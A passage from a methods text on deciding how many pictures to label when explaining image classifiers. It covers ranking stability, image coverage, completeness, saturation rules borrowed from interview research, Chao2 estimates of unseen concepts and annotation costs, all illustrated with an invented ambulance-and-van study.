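The second condition covers three rounds because comparing V only with the previous round would let it drift by up to 0.15 over three rounds. Chance changes in V are larger over the longer interval because the samples share fewer pictures. Between 80 and 200 pictures, these changes are about 1.2 times the standard error at 200, compared with half that standard error between 160 and 200.

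The third condition is needed because stability over time is not enough. *The Model Knows When to Stop* (2026) uses a similar pair of conditions to decide when a language model has read enough of a long document. The model's answer must be both stable and confident, because a stable answer can still be wrong. In labelling, the bootstrap measures only sampling error, so a consistent mistake by the annotators would pass both tests.

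The ambulance and van study fails the test after 200 pictures. The cross's V has changed by 0.06, and the sky is in the top five only about 60% of the time. If the cross's V stays at 0.35, the researchers can stop at 320 pictures at the earliest, when the result from 160 is no longer among the three previous ones. Chance changes in the other values could easily delay this, so they should expect to label between 300 and 500 pictures. A tolerance of 0.10 would let them stop sooner, but would not separate a V of 0.3 from one of 0.4.

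These settings are a judgement, and the rule is untested. The labels from the Delft experiments would be enough for a first test.

### When two mechanisms are tied

Some mechanisms are so close that separating them would take an impractical amount of labelling. The researchers would need roughly 18,000 pictures to reduce the standard error to half the 0.02 gap between the sky and the mirror. A rule that requires a clear fifth place could keep them labelling for years, so they need to decide in advance how to handle ties.

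One option is to call two mechanisms tied if neither ranks above the other in at least 80% of bootstrap repetitions. The consequences then depend on where the tie occurs:

- If both mechanisms are clearly in the top five, they share a rank, and a swap between them does not count as a change. The wheel and the cross are an example.
- If the tie is over the last place, the report names both, and the third condition applies to the pair. The sky and the mirror would pass if at least one of them was in the top five in 80% of repetitions. The second condition then covers all six mechanisms.

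Corsi and Urbano distinguish ties where two items really deserve the same rank from ties where nobody knows which comes first. Ties between mechanisms are nearly always of the second kind, and Kendall's tau has two versions for handling them. Suppose the wheel and the cross count as tied after 200 pictures but not after 160. One version averages tau over both possible orders, which gives (1.0 + 0.8)/2 = 0.9, and suits comparisons with a reference ranking. The other corrects for the information lost through the tie, which gives 0.95, and suits comparisons where neither ranking is the reference.

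Software may break ties without warning, for instance alphabetically. The tied mechanisms then appear in the same order every round, so the ranking looks more stable than it is. Corsi and Urbano found this effect in search engine results when they broke ties by document number.

Some ties arise because several mechanisms describe the same thing. Soilis printed coloured dates and times on pedestrian pictures and trained a model on them. After 200 labelled pictures, "yellow hour", "yellow minute" and the combination of the two all had a V of 0.60 and took the first three places. "White minute" and "white hour" followed with 0.53 and 0.52, so two features, a yellow time and a white time, filled the top five. More labels would not have helped, so it is better to group such near-duplicates before counting to k. Here, that would have left three places for other mechanisms.

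## Measuring how many images the labelled mechanisms explain

A ranking can be stable and still leave many pictures unexplained. If the top five mechanisms all occur in the same third of the pictures, more labelling may never change their order, but the list gives no reason for the model's predictions on the other two thirds. Image coverage measures this gap:

$$\text{image coverage} = \frac{\text{pictures with at least one listed mechanism}}{\text{all labelled pictures}}$$

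The denominator includes images in which annotators could not name anything. The list must exclude absences such as "no light", because "light" and "no light" together would cover every image.

### Partial and complete coverage

Most explanations have several marked areas, and naming one of them leaves the others unexplained. *Interactive Naming for Explaining Deep Neural Networks* therefore uses two measures. An explanation has partial coverage if the annotator named at least one of its important areas, and complete coverage if the annotator named all of them. Image coverage equals partial coverage when the list contains every concept the annotators found, and is usually lower when the list contains only the top five.

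For most of the 12 bird species, the study's five annotators left roughly 20% to 40% of the heatmaps unnamed. Partial coverage was still high for most annotators, but complete coverage was below 50% for most of them. The researchers plotted the values for each annotator without printing the numbers. They did print a breakdown for one annotator and four species, which gives these figures for partial coverage:

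| Species | Pictures | No named area | Partial coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laysan albatross | 60 | 10.0% | 90.0% |
| Crested auklet | 44 | 4.5% | 95.5% |
| Green jay | 57 | 8.8% | 91.2% |
| Black-capped vireo | 51 | 2.0% | 98.0% |

Much of the gap between the two measures is arithmetic. If an annotator names 70% of all heatmaps, an image with two heatmaps, about the average here, has a 91% chance of partial coverage but only a 49% chance of complete coverage, assuming that naming one heatmap does not affect the chance of naming the other. According to the researchers, the gap also arises because a single feature dominated the model's decision in most cases, and annotators found it hard to recognise the heatmaps produced by the weaker features.

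Low complete coverage may therefore be less serious than it looks, since the unlabelled areas often contributed little. But some of those heatmaps highlighted the edge of the image or an unclear patch of background, which the researchers treat as a possible warning sign about the classifier. Other heatmaps made sense to the annotator but were too rare to form a group, which a larger set of images might solve.

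More annotators would hardly have raised coverage, since it rose only slightly when the researchers counted a heatmap as named if any of the five people had named it. Coverage can therefore level off well below 100%, and labelling under a rule such as "label until 95% of pictures are covered" might never end.

### Greedy selection of a short list

Several mechanisms can occur in the same image, so the k most common mechanisms are not always the k that together cover the most images. Greedy selection accounts for this overlap by first choosing the mechanism that occurs in the most images and setting those images aside. It repeats this step on the remaining images until it has chosen k mechanisms.

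In the published breakdown for the crested auklet, a small seabird, for example, the annotator named a wing in 23 of the 44 pictures, a beak in 15, a crown in 14, a neck in five and feet in two. The beak is the second most frequent name, but 11 of the 15 pictures with a named beak also have a named wing, so wing and beak together cover only 27 pictures. Wing and crown were never named in the same picture, so together they cover 37. Greedy selection therefore takes the crown second, then the beak, which adds three pictures, and the neck, which adds two. These four names cover 42 pictures, and the other two pictures have no named area.

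Greedy selection can miss the best list. Suppose one mechanism covers 50 pictures and shares 25 of them with each of two others, which cover 40 pictures each and have none in common. A greedy list of two then covers 65 pictures, while the best list covers 80. A greedy list always covers at least 63% as many pictures as the best list of the same length. When the list is short, a computer can find the best one by checking every possible list. For example, 60 concepts allow about 5.5 million lists of five.

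### Coverage in the ambulance and van study

Suppose that greedy selection gives the following result for the 200 pictures in the invented study:

| Mechanism added | New pictures covered | Total covered | Image coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 80 | 80 | 40% |
| Stripe | 40 | 120 | 60% |
| Wheel | 20 | 140 | 70% |
| Cross | 12 | 152 | 76% |
| Sky | 8 | 160 | 80% |

If someone had chosen this list before seeing the pictures, the 95% interval around the 80% would be

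$$\pm\,1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{200}} \approx \pm\,5.5 \text{ percentage points},$$

or from about 74.5% to 85.5%.

Adding all 20 concepts seen in only one or two pictures would make the list five times as long and could cover at most 28 of the remaining 40 pictures, a gain of 14 percentage points. It makes more sense to look through the 40 uncovered pictures by hand, since the model must be using something in them that is not on the list.

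The 80% also includes some pictures it arguably shouldn't. With a V of about 0.60, the model would predict "ambulance" for roughly 70 of the 80 pictures with a light and "van" for the other 10. A light points towards "ambulance", so it can't explain why the model called those ten pictures vans. A stricter count would include a mechanism only when it points to the predicted class. Researchers should also report coverage for each class, because 80% overall could mean 95% of the ambulances and 65% of the vans.

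### How few explanations cover a set of images

In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) used algorithms instead of annotators to measure how many explanations it takes to cover a set of pictures. The software erases concepts from a network's internal representation of a picture and checks whether the prediction changes. An abductive explanation is a set of concepts that is enough to preserve the prediction when all the others are erased. For some pictures of ships, "harbour" alone was enough. A contrastive explanation is a set of concepts whose erasure changes the prediction. Both kinds must be minimal, with no superfluous concepts.

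The researchers grouped pictures by what the model did with them, such as cars it recognised correctly or satellite pictures of lakes it mistook for pasture. For each group they computed Maximum Coverage@K, the largest number of pictures that any K explanations can cover between them:

$$\mathrm{MaxCov@}K = \max_{|S|=K}\left|\bigcup_{X\in S} B^X\right|$$

Here $S$ is a list of K explanations and $B^X$ is the set of pictures to which explanation $X$ applies. The researchers approximated the maximum by greedy selection and divided it by the number of pictures in the group.

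In each of the four groups in the main results, at least one way of erasing concepts covered every picture with five or fewer explanations, and the second-best way needed no more than ten. Many of the remaining explanations applied to only a few pictures each. Explanations with one or two concepts tended to cover more pictures than longer ones.

This is encouraging for short lists, but annotators' labels will probably not reach full coverage as easily. A picture is easier to cover when it has more explanations. The software often found dozens or hundreds of valid explanations per picture, and in one case more than 10,000 on average, whereas annotators in the ambulance and van study name about three concepts. Canizales and colleagues also left out pictures for which one of their erasure methods failed to reproduce the prediction even with every concept kept. Similarly, leaving out pictures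 with no named area in a labelling study would raise coverage without explaining anything more.

High coverage also does not mean that a list is sensible. One of the five explanations that applied to the most pictures of ships that one model classified correctly combined "boat", "sausage", "wreck" and "sea".

Evidence from human annotators is similar but less detailed. *User‐guided global explanations for deep image recognition* (2021), a user study of interactive naming on two recognition tasks, found that participants could explain the results with a small number of visual concepts.

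### Why the list needs new images

Greedy selection favours mechanisms that happen to cover many of the sample pictures missed by earlier picks, so coverage measured on that sample is too high. Suppose ten concepts are candidates for the fifth pick, and each would add five pictures on average in a sample of 200. In any one sample, some will add more by chance and others fewer. If the concepts vary independently, the one that adds the most will add between eight and nine pictures on average, about as many as the sky does in the example. In a new sample of 200, the same concept would add only five on average.

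The bias grows with the length of the list. Greedy selection may add a concept that has been seen in only one picture. The concept then covers that picture, but it may not appear in any of the next 200. Someone who kept adding such concepts could bring coverage close to 100% without learning much about how the model treats other pictures.

Researchers can score the list on pictures that they didn't use to choose it. A single round of 40 is too small for this, because at 80% coverage the 95% interval would be about 12 points either side. With cross-validation, they can test on all 200 pictures. They choose a list from four of the five rounds, score it on the fifth, and repeat until each round has been the test once. The average coverage will be slightly too low, because each list is chosen from only 160 pictures. The final report can give the list chosen from all 200 and the cross-validated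 coverage.

As a related check, Canizales and colleagues randomly split the pictures in each group into two sets and compared the most frequent explanations in each. These were similar in most cases, which suggests that their lists are stable. However, they measured coverage on the same pictures they used to select the explanations.

### Coverage and completeness

Image coverage counts pictures, and does not test whether the listed mechanisms are enough to predict what the model will do. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a completeness score for that purpose. They represent each concept as a direction in the network's internal activity and compute how strongly each picture matches it. A small extra network learns to turn these concept scores back into internal activity, and the classifier's own final layers,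 which stay unchanged, turn that activity into a prediction. The score is

$$\eta = \frac{a_{\text{concepts}} - a_{\text{random}}}{a_{\text{model}} - a_{\text{random}}}$$

where $a_{\text{concepts}}$ is the best accuracy achievable from the concept scores alone, $a_{\text{model}}$ is the accuracy of the original model and $a_{\text{random}}$ is the accuracy of guessing. If the model is right 90% of the time, guessing 50% and the concepts 70%, completeness is 20/40, or 0.5. In a test on film reviews, four concepts reached 0.97. The original model had an accuracy of 90%, so with equal numbers of positive and negative reviews the four concepts alone would be right almost 89% of the time.

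A list can cover every picture and still have a completeness of zero. If annotators find a wheel in every ambulance and every van, "wheel" has an image coverage of 100%, but it doesn't help predict a picture's class. Conversely, if a light appears in every picture that the model calls an ambulance and in none that it calls a van, "light" may cover only half the pictures, but its completeness is 1 because the absence of a light identifies the vans.

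Yeh and colleagues describe a subtler case, in which the list includes almost all of the model's concepts. Suppose a model uses six concepts, each appearing independently in half the pictures, and outputs "yes" whenever an odd number of them is present. A list of five of these concepts covers 97% of the pictures, but its completeness is zero because the sixth concept always determines whether the total is odd or even. Cramér's V would not reveal the problem, since each concept on its own has a V of zero. Few image classifiers are likely to work this way, but a milder version of the problem is plausible wherever a model responds to combinations of concepts.

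Completeness also gives a fairer account of what each mechanism contributes. In the greedy table, the stripe gets credit only for pictures without a light, and would get more if it came first. Yeh and colleagues avoid this dependence on order with ConceptSHAP, which averages what a concept adds to completeness over every possible order of adding the concepts. The same averaging would work for image coverage.

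Their score measures accuracy against the correct labels, not against the model's own predictions. Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, use a definition that suits explanation annotation better, based on how closely any function of the concepts can reproduce the model's own outputs. They also prove that the remaining error is at most the error made in rebuilding the network's internal activity from the concepts, multiplied by a constant that reflects how sensitive the final layers are to changes in that activity. The guarantee applies to concepts that software extracts from inside the network, but annotators' words have no such link to its internal activity.

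Researchers can still estimate completeness roughly from a table of labels. They can fit a simple classifier, such as the decision tree Soilis used, to predict the model's output class from the listed mechanisms, then score it on other pictures. Because the classifier is scored against the model's own output, $a_{\text{model}}$ is 1. In the invented study, the rule "ambulance if there is a light, otherwise van" would be right for about 70 ambulances and 90 vans, or 80% of the pictures. With guessing at 50%, completeness is (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.6, although the light covers only 40% of the pictures.

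### A stopping rule based on coverage gained

The coverage of a list with a fixed length does not have to rise as labelling continues. Additional pictures are useful only if they lead to a better list, so the rule should measure how much better the new list is. With k = 5 and rounds of 40, the researchers could do the following after each round, once they have reached their minimum number of pictures:

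1. Take the list they had three rounds ago and compute its coverage on the 120 pictures labelled since then.
2. Choose a new list of five from all the pictures and compute its coverage on the same 120.
3. Stop if the new list covers less than 3 percentage points more than the old one, an average gain of less than one point per round.

Suppose the ambulance and van study has reached 320 pictures, and the mirror has replaced the sky in the list of top five mechanisms. The old list covers 92 of the latest 120 pictures and the new list covers 95, a gain of 2.5 percentage points, so the researchers can stop labelling.

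Comparing both lists on the same pictures removes much of the noise, because only the pictures that just one list covers affect the result. If the new list covers six pictures that the old one misses, and misses three that the old one covers, the gain and its standard error are both about 2.5 points, so the rule can't detect small improvements reliably. At least the error tends to favour more labelling, since the 120 pictures were used to choose the new list but not the old one. The 3-point limit is a judgement, and the rule still needs testing on real labels.

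The rule can also end the labelling when coverage is low. If both lists cover only about half the pictures, more labelling of the same kind is unlikely to help, and the next step depends on what the uncovered pictures contain. If annotators named concepts in them, a longer list would raise coverage. If they found nothing to name, the researchers should check the saliency maps and the pictures before starting another round of labelling.

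## Estimating how many mechanisms have not been seen yet

Rankings and image coverage describe only the concepts that annotators have already named. A developer looking for rare shortcuts also needs to know how many concepts are still missing. The simplest rule, which comes from interview research, is to stop after a run of pictures that adds no new concept, but such a run is weak evidence that the list is complete. Ecologists' methods for estimating how many species they have not yet seen make better use of the labels.

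### Saturation in interview research

Interview researchers attach codes, short labels for ideas, to passages in a transcript, much as annotators attach names to marked areas. Guest, Bunce and Johnson (2006), in *How Many Interviews Are Enough?*, tested how soon new codes stop appearing. They used 60 interviews about sexual behaviour and honesty in surveys, 30 with women in Ghana and then 30 with women in Nigeria, and analysed them in rounds of six:

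| Interviews | New codes | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | 80 | 80 |
| 7–12 | 20 | 100 |
| 13–18 | 5 | 105 |
| 19–24 | 2 | 107 |
| 25–30 | 2 | 109 |
| 31–36 | 2 | 111 |
| 37–42 | 0 | 111 |
| 43–48 | 1 | 112 |
| 49–54 | 1 | 113 |
| 55–60 | 1 | 114 |

The first twelve interviews produced 92% of the codes for Ghana. Guest, Bunce and Johnson concluded that twelve are usually enough to understand what a fairly uniform group has in common, but warned that varied groups and vague topics need more.

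Their table also contains a false stop, since interviews 37 to 42 added no codes but each of the next three rounds added one. These late codes were probably minor, as the researchers considered four of the five codes from Nigeria to be variations on existing ones. The first six interviews had produced 34 of the 36 codes that applied to the most interviews, but only 62% of the 39 that applied to the fewest. In *(I Can’t Get No) Saturation*, van Rijnsoever (2017) found a related pattern in simulations, where the sample size needed to see every code depended more on how likely the codes were to come up than on how many there were.

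Other studies report saturation after similar numbers of interviews. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* (2026) gives around 12 to 20 for fairly uniform groups, and a review by Hennink and Kaiser (2022) found a range of 9 to 17. However, Squire, Giombi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Determining an Appropriate Sample Size for Qualitative Interviews* that there is no agreed minimum. These numbers would not apply to pictures, because six interviews produced 80 codes, while six pictures in the ambulance and van study contain about 18 concept occurrences, many of them repeats.

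### Base size, run length and threshold

The form of the rule is easier to reuse. *Characterising and justifying sample size sufficiency in interview-based studies* describes a version by Francis and colleagues, in which researchers analyse an initial sample of, say, ten interviews and stop once three more in a row add no new theme.

Guest, Namey and Chen (2020), in *A simple method to assess and report thematic saturation in qualitative research*, made this rule more flexible by giving it three settings. The base size is the number of interviews in the initial sample, the run length is the number of interviews in each check, and the threshold is the largest acceptable amount of new information, as a percentage of the codes in the base. In their example, the first four interviews yield 37 codes, the run length is two and the threshold is 5%:

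| Run | New codes | Share of the base |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews 5 and 6 | 4 + 3 = 7 | 19% |
| Interviews 6 and 7 | 3 + 1 = 4 | 11% |
| Interviews 7 and 8 | 1 + 0 = 1 | 3% |

The researcher stops after the eighth interview. *Resident and Family Carer Perspectives* (2026), a study of Australian care homes, applied the rule with a 5% threshold.

To test the rule, Guest, Namey and Chen drew 10,000 bootstrap samples from each of three earlier interview studies and recorded the share of each study's codes that had turned up by the stopping point. These are the medians for a base size of four:

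| Rule | Study 1 (93 codes) | Study 2 (85 codes) | Study 3 (55 codes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 5% new, run of two | 78% | 79% | 64% |
| At most 5% new, run of three | 83% | 82% | 71% |
| Nothing new, run of two | 87% | 87% | 69% |
| Nothing new, run of three | 90% | 89% | 76% |

Even after two interviews in a row with nothing new, a typical researcher had found 69% to 87% of the known codes. In the third study, which had the most varied participants, one in twenty samples contained about half of the codes or fewer at the stopping point. The base size made almost no difference.

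The bootstrap probably makes the rule look somewhat worse than it is, because it can draw the same interview twice and the second copy never adds a code. But the percentages leave out any codes that nobody found in the full studies, so the true shares could be lower.

### Braun and Clarke's objection

In *To saturate or not to saturate?*, published online in 2019, Braun and Clarke disagree with attempts to set the number of interviews needed for saturation in thematic analysis. They argue that in reflexive thematic analysis, researchers generate meaning by interpreting the data rather than finding it ready-made. The decision to stop is therefore subjective, and researchers cannot settle it entirely in advance.

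Guest, Bunce and Johnson had already conceded part of this point in 2006. They accepted that anyone could find new themes in the same transcripts, so they asked how many interviews are enough for a given set of analysts, method and aim. Guest, Namey and Chen also admit that the threshold is subjective, but compare it to the significance level in a statistical test, which is a convention too. They think researchers should state their settings and let readers judge. Another response is to replace saturation with "information power", which bases the sample size on factors such as how narrow the aim is and how much relevant information each interview provides. This helps with planning but doesn't identify when to stop.

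The objection is weaker for explanation annotation. According to Simply Psychology's *Data Saturation In Thematic Analysis*, Braun and Clarke think saturation suits structured coding better than reflexive analysis, and naming a lemon in a marked area takes little interpretation. But someone still has to decide whether "fin" is one concept or two, so an estimate of how many concepts are missing only makes sense for a fixed level of detail.

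Guest, Namey and Chen also object to probability-based methods because interview researchers rarely choose participants at random. Researchers who label pictures can usually choose them at random, so they have less reason to avoid these methods.

### What 40 pictures without a new concept show

Suppose the next round of the ambulance and van study adds no new concept. If each picture had a 7.2% chance of containing one, a round with none would still have a 5% probability. The 95% upper limit is therefore a new concept in about one picture in 14. For three interviews that add nothing new, the limit is 63%.

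These limits apply to one run that the researcher chose in advance. Someone who keeps labelling until such a run appears has many chances to get one by luck. If $p$ stays at 7.2%, the probabilities are as follows:

| When the researcher checks | Chance of stopping within 200 pictures |
|---|---|
| Once, after a single round of 40 | 5% |
| After each of five rounds of 40 | 23% |
| After every picture, looking back over the last 40 | 52% |

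In a real study, $p$ falls as the list grows, so the exact figures will differ, but each extra check is still another chance to stop too early.

The rule also ignores how often each concept has appeared. A list is much more likely to be complete if every concept on it has appeared ten times than if many have appeared only once.

### Good–Turing sample coverage

The estimators from ecology start from the rare concepts on the list. Of the 60 concepts in the ambulance and van study, 12 appeared in exactly one image and 8 in exactly two. The study had 600 image-concept pairs.

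Now remove one of the 600 pairs at random. Its concept disappears from the list only if that was its sole sighting, which is true of 12 pairs. So 2% of the time, the removed pair would have been a discovery if it had come last. The next concept an annotator names has about the same chance of being new. This is the idea behind the Good–Turing estimator of sample coverage:

$$\hat C = 1-\frac{Q_1}{U} = 1-\frac{12}{600} = 0.98$$

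where $Q_1$ is the number of concepts seen in exactly one picture and $U$ is the number of image-concept pairs. About 98% of all concept occurrences, including those in pictures nobody has labelled, belong to concepts already on the list.

With three concepts per picture, the remaining 2% means that the next picture should contain 0.06 new concepts on average, so roughly one picture in 17 would add a new concept.

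### The Chao2 lower bound

Sample coverage does not show how many concepts make up the missing 2%, which could be one fairly common concept or a hundred very rare ones. The statistician Anne Chao's Chao2 estimator uses the number of concepts seen twice to help estimate how many are missing.

To see how, assume for the moment that all rare concepts are equally common and that each appears $\lambda$ times on average in 200 pictures. Under the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare events, the numbers of concepts seen zero times, once and twice are in the proportions $1 : \lambda : \lambda^2/2$. The number seen twice divided by the number seen once is therefore $\lambda/2$. Here that ratio is 8/12, so $\lambda$ is about 1.33. The number seen once divided by the number never seen is $\lambda$, so the estimated number of unseen concepts is 12/1.33 = 9.

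With a small correction for the number of pictures $n$, the formula is

$$\hat S = S_{\text{obs}} + \frac{n-1}{n}\cdot\frac{Q_1^2}{2Q_2} = 60 + \frac{199}{200}\cdot\frac{12^2}{2\cdot 8} \approx 69$$

where $S_{\text{obs}}$ is the number of concepts found and $Q_2$ the number seen in exactly two pictures. If $Q_2$ is zero, the formula breaks down. A common alternative replaces $Q_1^2/(2Q_2)$ with $Q_1(Q_1-1)/(2(Q_2+1))$, which would give about 67 concepts here.

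Real concepts vary in how common they are. The more they vary, the more unseen concepts there can be for the same values of $Q_1$ and $Q_2$, so the estimate is a lower bound. Suppose the collection also contained 50 concepts that each occur in one picture in 10,000. A sample of 200 pictures would include, on average, one of them. Seeing that one would raise the estimate of unseen concepts from 9 to about 10.5, but the true number would be about 58.

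Random variation adds further uncertainty. The usual variance formula gives a 95% interval of about 62 to 93 around the estimate of 69. "About nine or more" is a fair summary of what the study supports.

### Why 98% and 87% are both right

The list contains 60 of an estimated 69 concepts, or 87%. Sample coverage is higher, at 98%, because it weights each concept by how often it occurs, and the nine missing concepts are rare. Together they make up 2% of the occurrences, or about 0.2% each. A concept on the list averages about 1.6%, roughly seven times as much.

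The 98% figure is useful to a developer who wants to know what a typical explanation contains. Anyone looking for rare shortcuts should report the 87% figure and warn that it may be too high.

The missing concepts are unlikely to affect the top mechanisms, because each appears in about 0.7% of pictures by the estimate above. Even if a missing concept appeared only in one of two equally common classes, its V would be about 0.08.

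### How many more pictures the list needs

The same numbers predict how quickly the list will grow. Let $\hat Q_0$ be the estimated number of unseen concepts, here 8.96 before rounding, and $r$ the estimated share of pictures in which each of them appears:

$$r = \frac{2Q_2}{(n-1)Q_1+2Q_2} = \frac{16}{2404} \approx 0.0067$$

The chance that an unseen concept stays hidden for another $t$ pictures is $(1-r)^t$, so the expected number of new concepts is

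$$\hat Q_0\left[1-(1-r)^t\right].$$

For the next 40 pictures, the estimate is 8.96 × (1 − 0.77), or about 2.1 new concepts. If there are nine unseen concepts of this frequency, there is a 9% chance that the round will reveal none of them. Stopping would be more likely under Guest, Namey and Chen's rule. If the first round of 40 pictures produced 40 concepts, a 5% threshold would allow two new ones per round, and the chance of seeing two or fewer is about 65%.

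Chao and colleagues (2009) solved the equation for $t$, which gives the number of extra pictures needed to find a share $g$ of the estimated total:

$$t = \frac{\ln\left(1-\dfrac{g\hat S-S_{\text{obs}}}{\hat Q_0}\right)}{\ln(1-r)}$$

To reach 95%, the study needs 0.95 × 68.96 = 65.5 concepts, or 5.5 more than it has. The formula gives $t$ = ln(0.385)/ln(0.9933), or about 143 pictures. Other targets give these results:

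| Share of the estimated total | More pictures | Pictures in all |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 39 | 239 |
| 95% | 143 | 343 |
| 99% | 384 | 584 |

Each figure is an average, so a study could need more pictures or fewer. All the figures are probably too low, because they treat a lower bound as the true number of concepts. If the true number is 93, the study has found 65% of the concepts, and reaching 95% of the lower bound of 69 would raise that to about 70%.

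### Testing the estimators on crowd-made lists

None of the studies discussed here tests these estimators on labelled explanations, but one tests them on lists made by crowd workers. For *Getting It All from the Crowd*, Trushkowsky, Kraska and colleagues (2012) paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk one cent to name one member of a set, such as the 50 US states, the 192 member countries of the United Nations or ice cream flavours. The researchers used two estimators by Chao. Chao84 is the counterpart of Chao2 for single answers, while Chao92 starts from sample coverage and adjusts for how unevenly the answers are spread.

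The estimates for the states were close to 50 and had settled by 150 answers, although it took 225 answers on average to collect all 50. The estimates for the countries were good on average over five runs but varied considerably between runs. The estimate for ice cream flavours never settled, because workers kept adding rare flavours.

Trushkowsky and colleagues also predicted how many new items the next batch of answers would contain. Their formula, by Shen and colleagues, is built like the one above and gives the same 2.1 concepts for the ambulance and van study. Some of the results were:

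| Set | Answers so far | Further answers | Predicted new items | Actual new items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US states | 150 | 100 | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| UN countries | 200 | 100 | 22.7 | 22.8 |
| UN countries | 800 | 200 | 5.3 | 7.6 |
| Ice cream flavours | 1,000 | 100 | 17.8 | 30 |
| Ice cream flavours | 2,000 | 100 | 15.3 | 12 |

The close matches for states and countries are averages over nine and five runs respectively, which smooth out errors in individual runs. The single run for ice cream is closer to a real labelling study, and its first prediction was little more than half the true number. Predictions also became less reliable further ahead, especially when they covered more additional answers than had already been collected.

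Annotators' concepts, like ice cream flavours, have no official list, and people can always be more specific. For such sets, Trushkowsky and colleagues think it makes more sense to predict the next few discoveries than the total. They cite the statistician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1953 that one can usually estimate only a lower bound for the number of species.

*Non-Parametric Class Completeness Estimators for Collaborative Knowledge Graphs* (Luggen et al., 2019) also uses species estimators to judge how complete the classes of items are in Wikidata, which volunteers compile.

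### Labels and pictures that distort the estimate

Chao2 squares the number of concepts seen once, so a few questionable labels can change it considerably. The table shows what happens to the ambulance and van study in four cases:

| Case | Concepts found | Seen once | Seen twice | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 60 | 12 | 8 | 69 |
| Four synonyms merged into "flash light" | 56 | 8 | 8 | 60 |
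| Six finer words introduced in the last round | 66 | 18 | 8 | 86 |
| Near-duplicates turn three single sightings into double ones | 60 | 9 | 11 | 64 |
| Concepts in only one or two pictures deleted | 40 | 0 | 0 | 40 |

Spelling variants and synonyms are the most common problem. A misspelling such as "strpe" is counted as a rare concept, which raises the formula's estimate of how many concepts are missing. Trushkowsky and colleagues cleaned and checked their workers' answers by hand before computing anything. Someone labelling explanations should at least read every concept seen once or twice, which in this study means 20 words.

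More specific labels have a similar effect. If annotators start writing "side window" and "rear window" in the last round, the estimate rises to 86 unless the researchers recode the earlier rounds with the same labels.

Near-duplicate images lower the estimate because they turn a concept seen once into a concept seen twice. For example, two photographs of the same ambulance, taken a moment apart, show the same rare sticker. The formula treats the second sighting as independent evidence that the sticker is fairly common. It is safer to count pictures of the same vehicle, or frames from the same video, as one picture.

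The ban on small groups in *Interactive Naming for Explaining Deep Neural Networks* would produce the last case. With no rare concepts left, sample coverage rises to 100% and the estimated number of unseen concepts falls to zero. Majority votes can have the same effect on a smaller scale, so researchers should compute the estimate before they filter the labels.

Individual annotators can distort the counts too. In the crowd experiments, workers rarely gave the same answer twice, so one person who submitted many answers could fill the list with items nobody else had named yet. This made the estimates too high. Trushkowsky and colleagues therefore limited how many such items each worker could add to the calculation, which greatly reduced the error in two of the runs for UN countries. Annotators who describe pictures repeat themselves, but one may have an unusual vocabulary. If one annotator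 supplied eight of the 12 concepts seen once, someone should check whether the other annotators use different words for the same things.

Finally, the formulas assume that every picture was equally likely to be selected. If the sampling was class-balanced, the estimate applies to a collection with classes of equal size. Simple counts no longer give a valid estimate under importance sampling.

### A rule based on predicted discoveries

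Researchers who want a fairly complete list can use a prediction to decide when to stop, instead of waiting for a run with nothing new. After each round, they clean the labels and recompute $Q_1$ and $Q_2$. They stop when the formula predicts fewer than one new concept in the next round of 40. If the ambulance and van study goes as expected, it will reach this point after three more rounds, at 320 pictures, with about four of the estimated 69 concepts still unseen.

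The prediction varies less by chance than the result of a single round. At 200 pictures, its standard error is about 0.7 concepts, while the number of new concepts in one round of 40 has a standard deviation of about 1.3. This advantage depends on the assumptions about pictures and labels, so the researchers should also compare earlier predictions with the number of new concepts annotators then found. If the predictions for the last three rounds add up to six new concepts and the annotators found twelve, the estimate is too low or the labelling has changed.

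The threshold of one concept is a judgement, and nobody has tested this rule on labelled explanations. The predictions may also never reach the threshold. If they barely fall from one round to the next, the collection probably has a long tail of rare concepts, as the ice cream flavours did. A complete list is then impractical, and the decision to stop depends on whether a few more rare concepts are worth another round.

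## Deciding whether the next round is worth its cost

In the ambulance and van study, the next round of 40 pictures should add about two of the roughly nine concepts still missing from the list. Whether to go ahead depends on the cost of those pictures and the value of two more concepts, and the cost is much easier to work out.

### What a round costs

Balayn and colleagues put ten pictures in each crowdsourcing task and had three workers complete every task. Each worker took 28 minutes on average, or 2.8 minutes per picture, so each picture took 8.4 minutes of combined working time.

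| Pictures | Worker-hours | Pay at 15 dollars an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 5.6 | 84 |
| 100 | 14 | 210 |
| 300 | 42 | 630 |
| 400 | 56 | 840 |

Balayn and colleagues do not report what they paid, so the rate of 15 dollars an hour, including platform fees, is invented. Specialists cost far more. Pullar-Strecker and colleagues use a median US radiologist's salary of 425,890 dollars for 2,087 working hours, or about 204 dollars an hour. At that rate, the 5.6 hours for a round would cost about 1,140 dollars.

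The crowd workers' times varied widely, with a standard deviation of 11 minutes. Most of those who finished in under 15 minutes described only one or two simple areas per picture, while slower workers averaged 2.8. Crowd platforms normally pay per task, so a 7-dollar task would yield about 28 annotations from a slower worker but only 10 to 20 from a hasty one. If the times followed a normal distribution, about 12% of tasks would have taken less than 15 minutes. Paying other workers to redo those tasks would raise the cost of a round from 84 to about 95 dollars.

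Crowd work can cost more than a trained annotator. At the pace Soilis reports, one trained annotator could label 300 pictures in about three to five hours, compared with 42 hours for the crowd. Even at $50 an hour, that would cost no more than about $260, less than half the crowd's $630. With the crowd, three people look at each picture and describe it in their own words, which may justify the extra cost in an exploratory study.

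Someone also has to check and reconcile the labels after each round. If this takes a researcher two hours at 50 dollars an hour, a round costs 100 dollars plus 2.10 dollars per picture, or 184 dollars for 40 pictures and 268 dollars for 80. Larger rounds cost less per picture, but they are more likely to run past the best stopping point.

Writing the instructions and running a pilot also cost money, but only once. The researchers have already spent that money, along with the cost of the first five rounds, and can't get it back whether they stop or continue, so it shouldn't affect whether they label a sixth round.

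### The marginal rule

Under the marginal rule, researchers continue as long as the expected value of the next round's findings exceeds its cost. If each new concept is worth $v$, the next round should bring $D$ new concepts and the round costs $C$, they continue while

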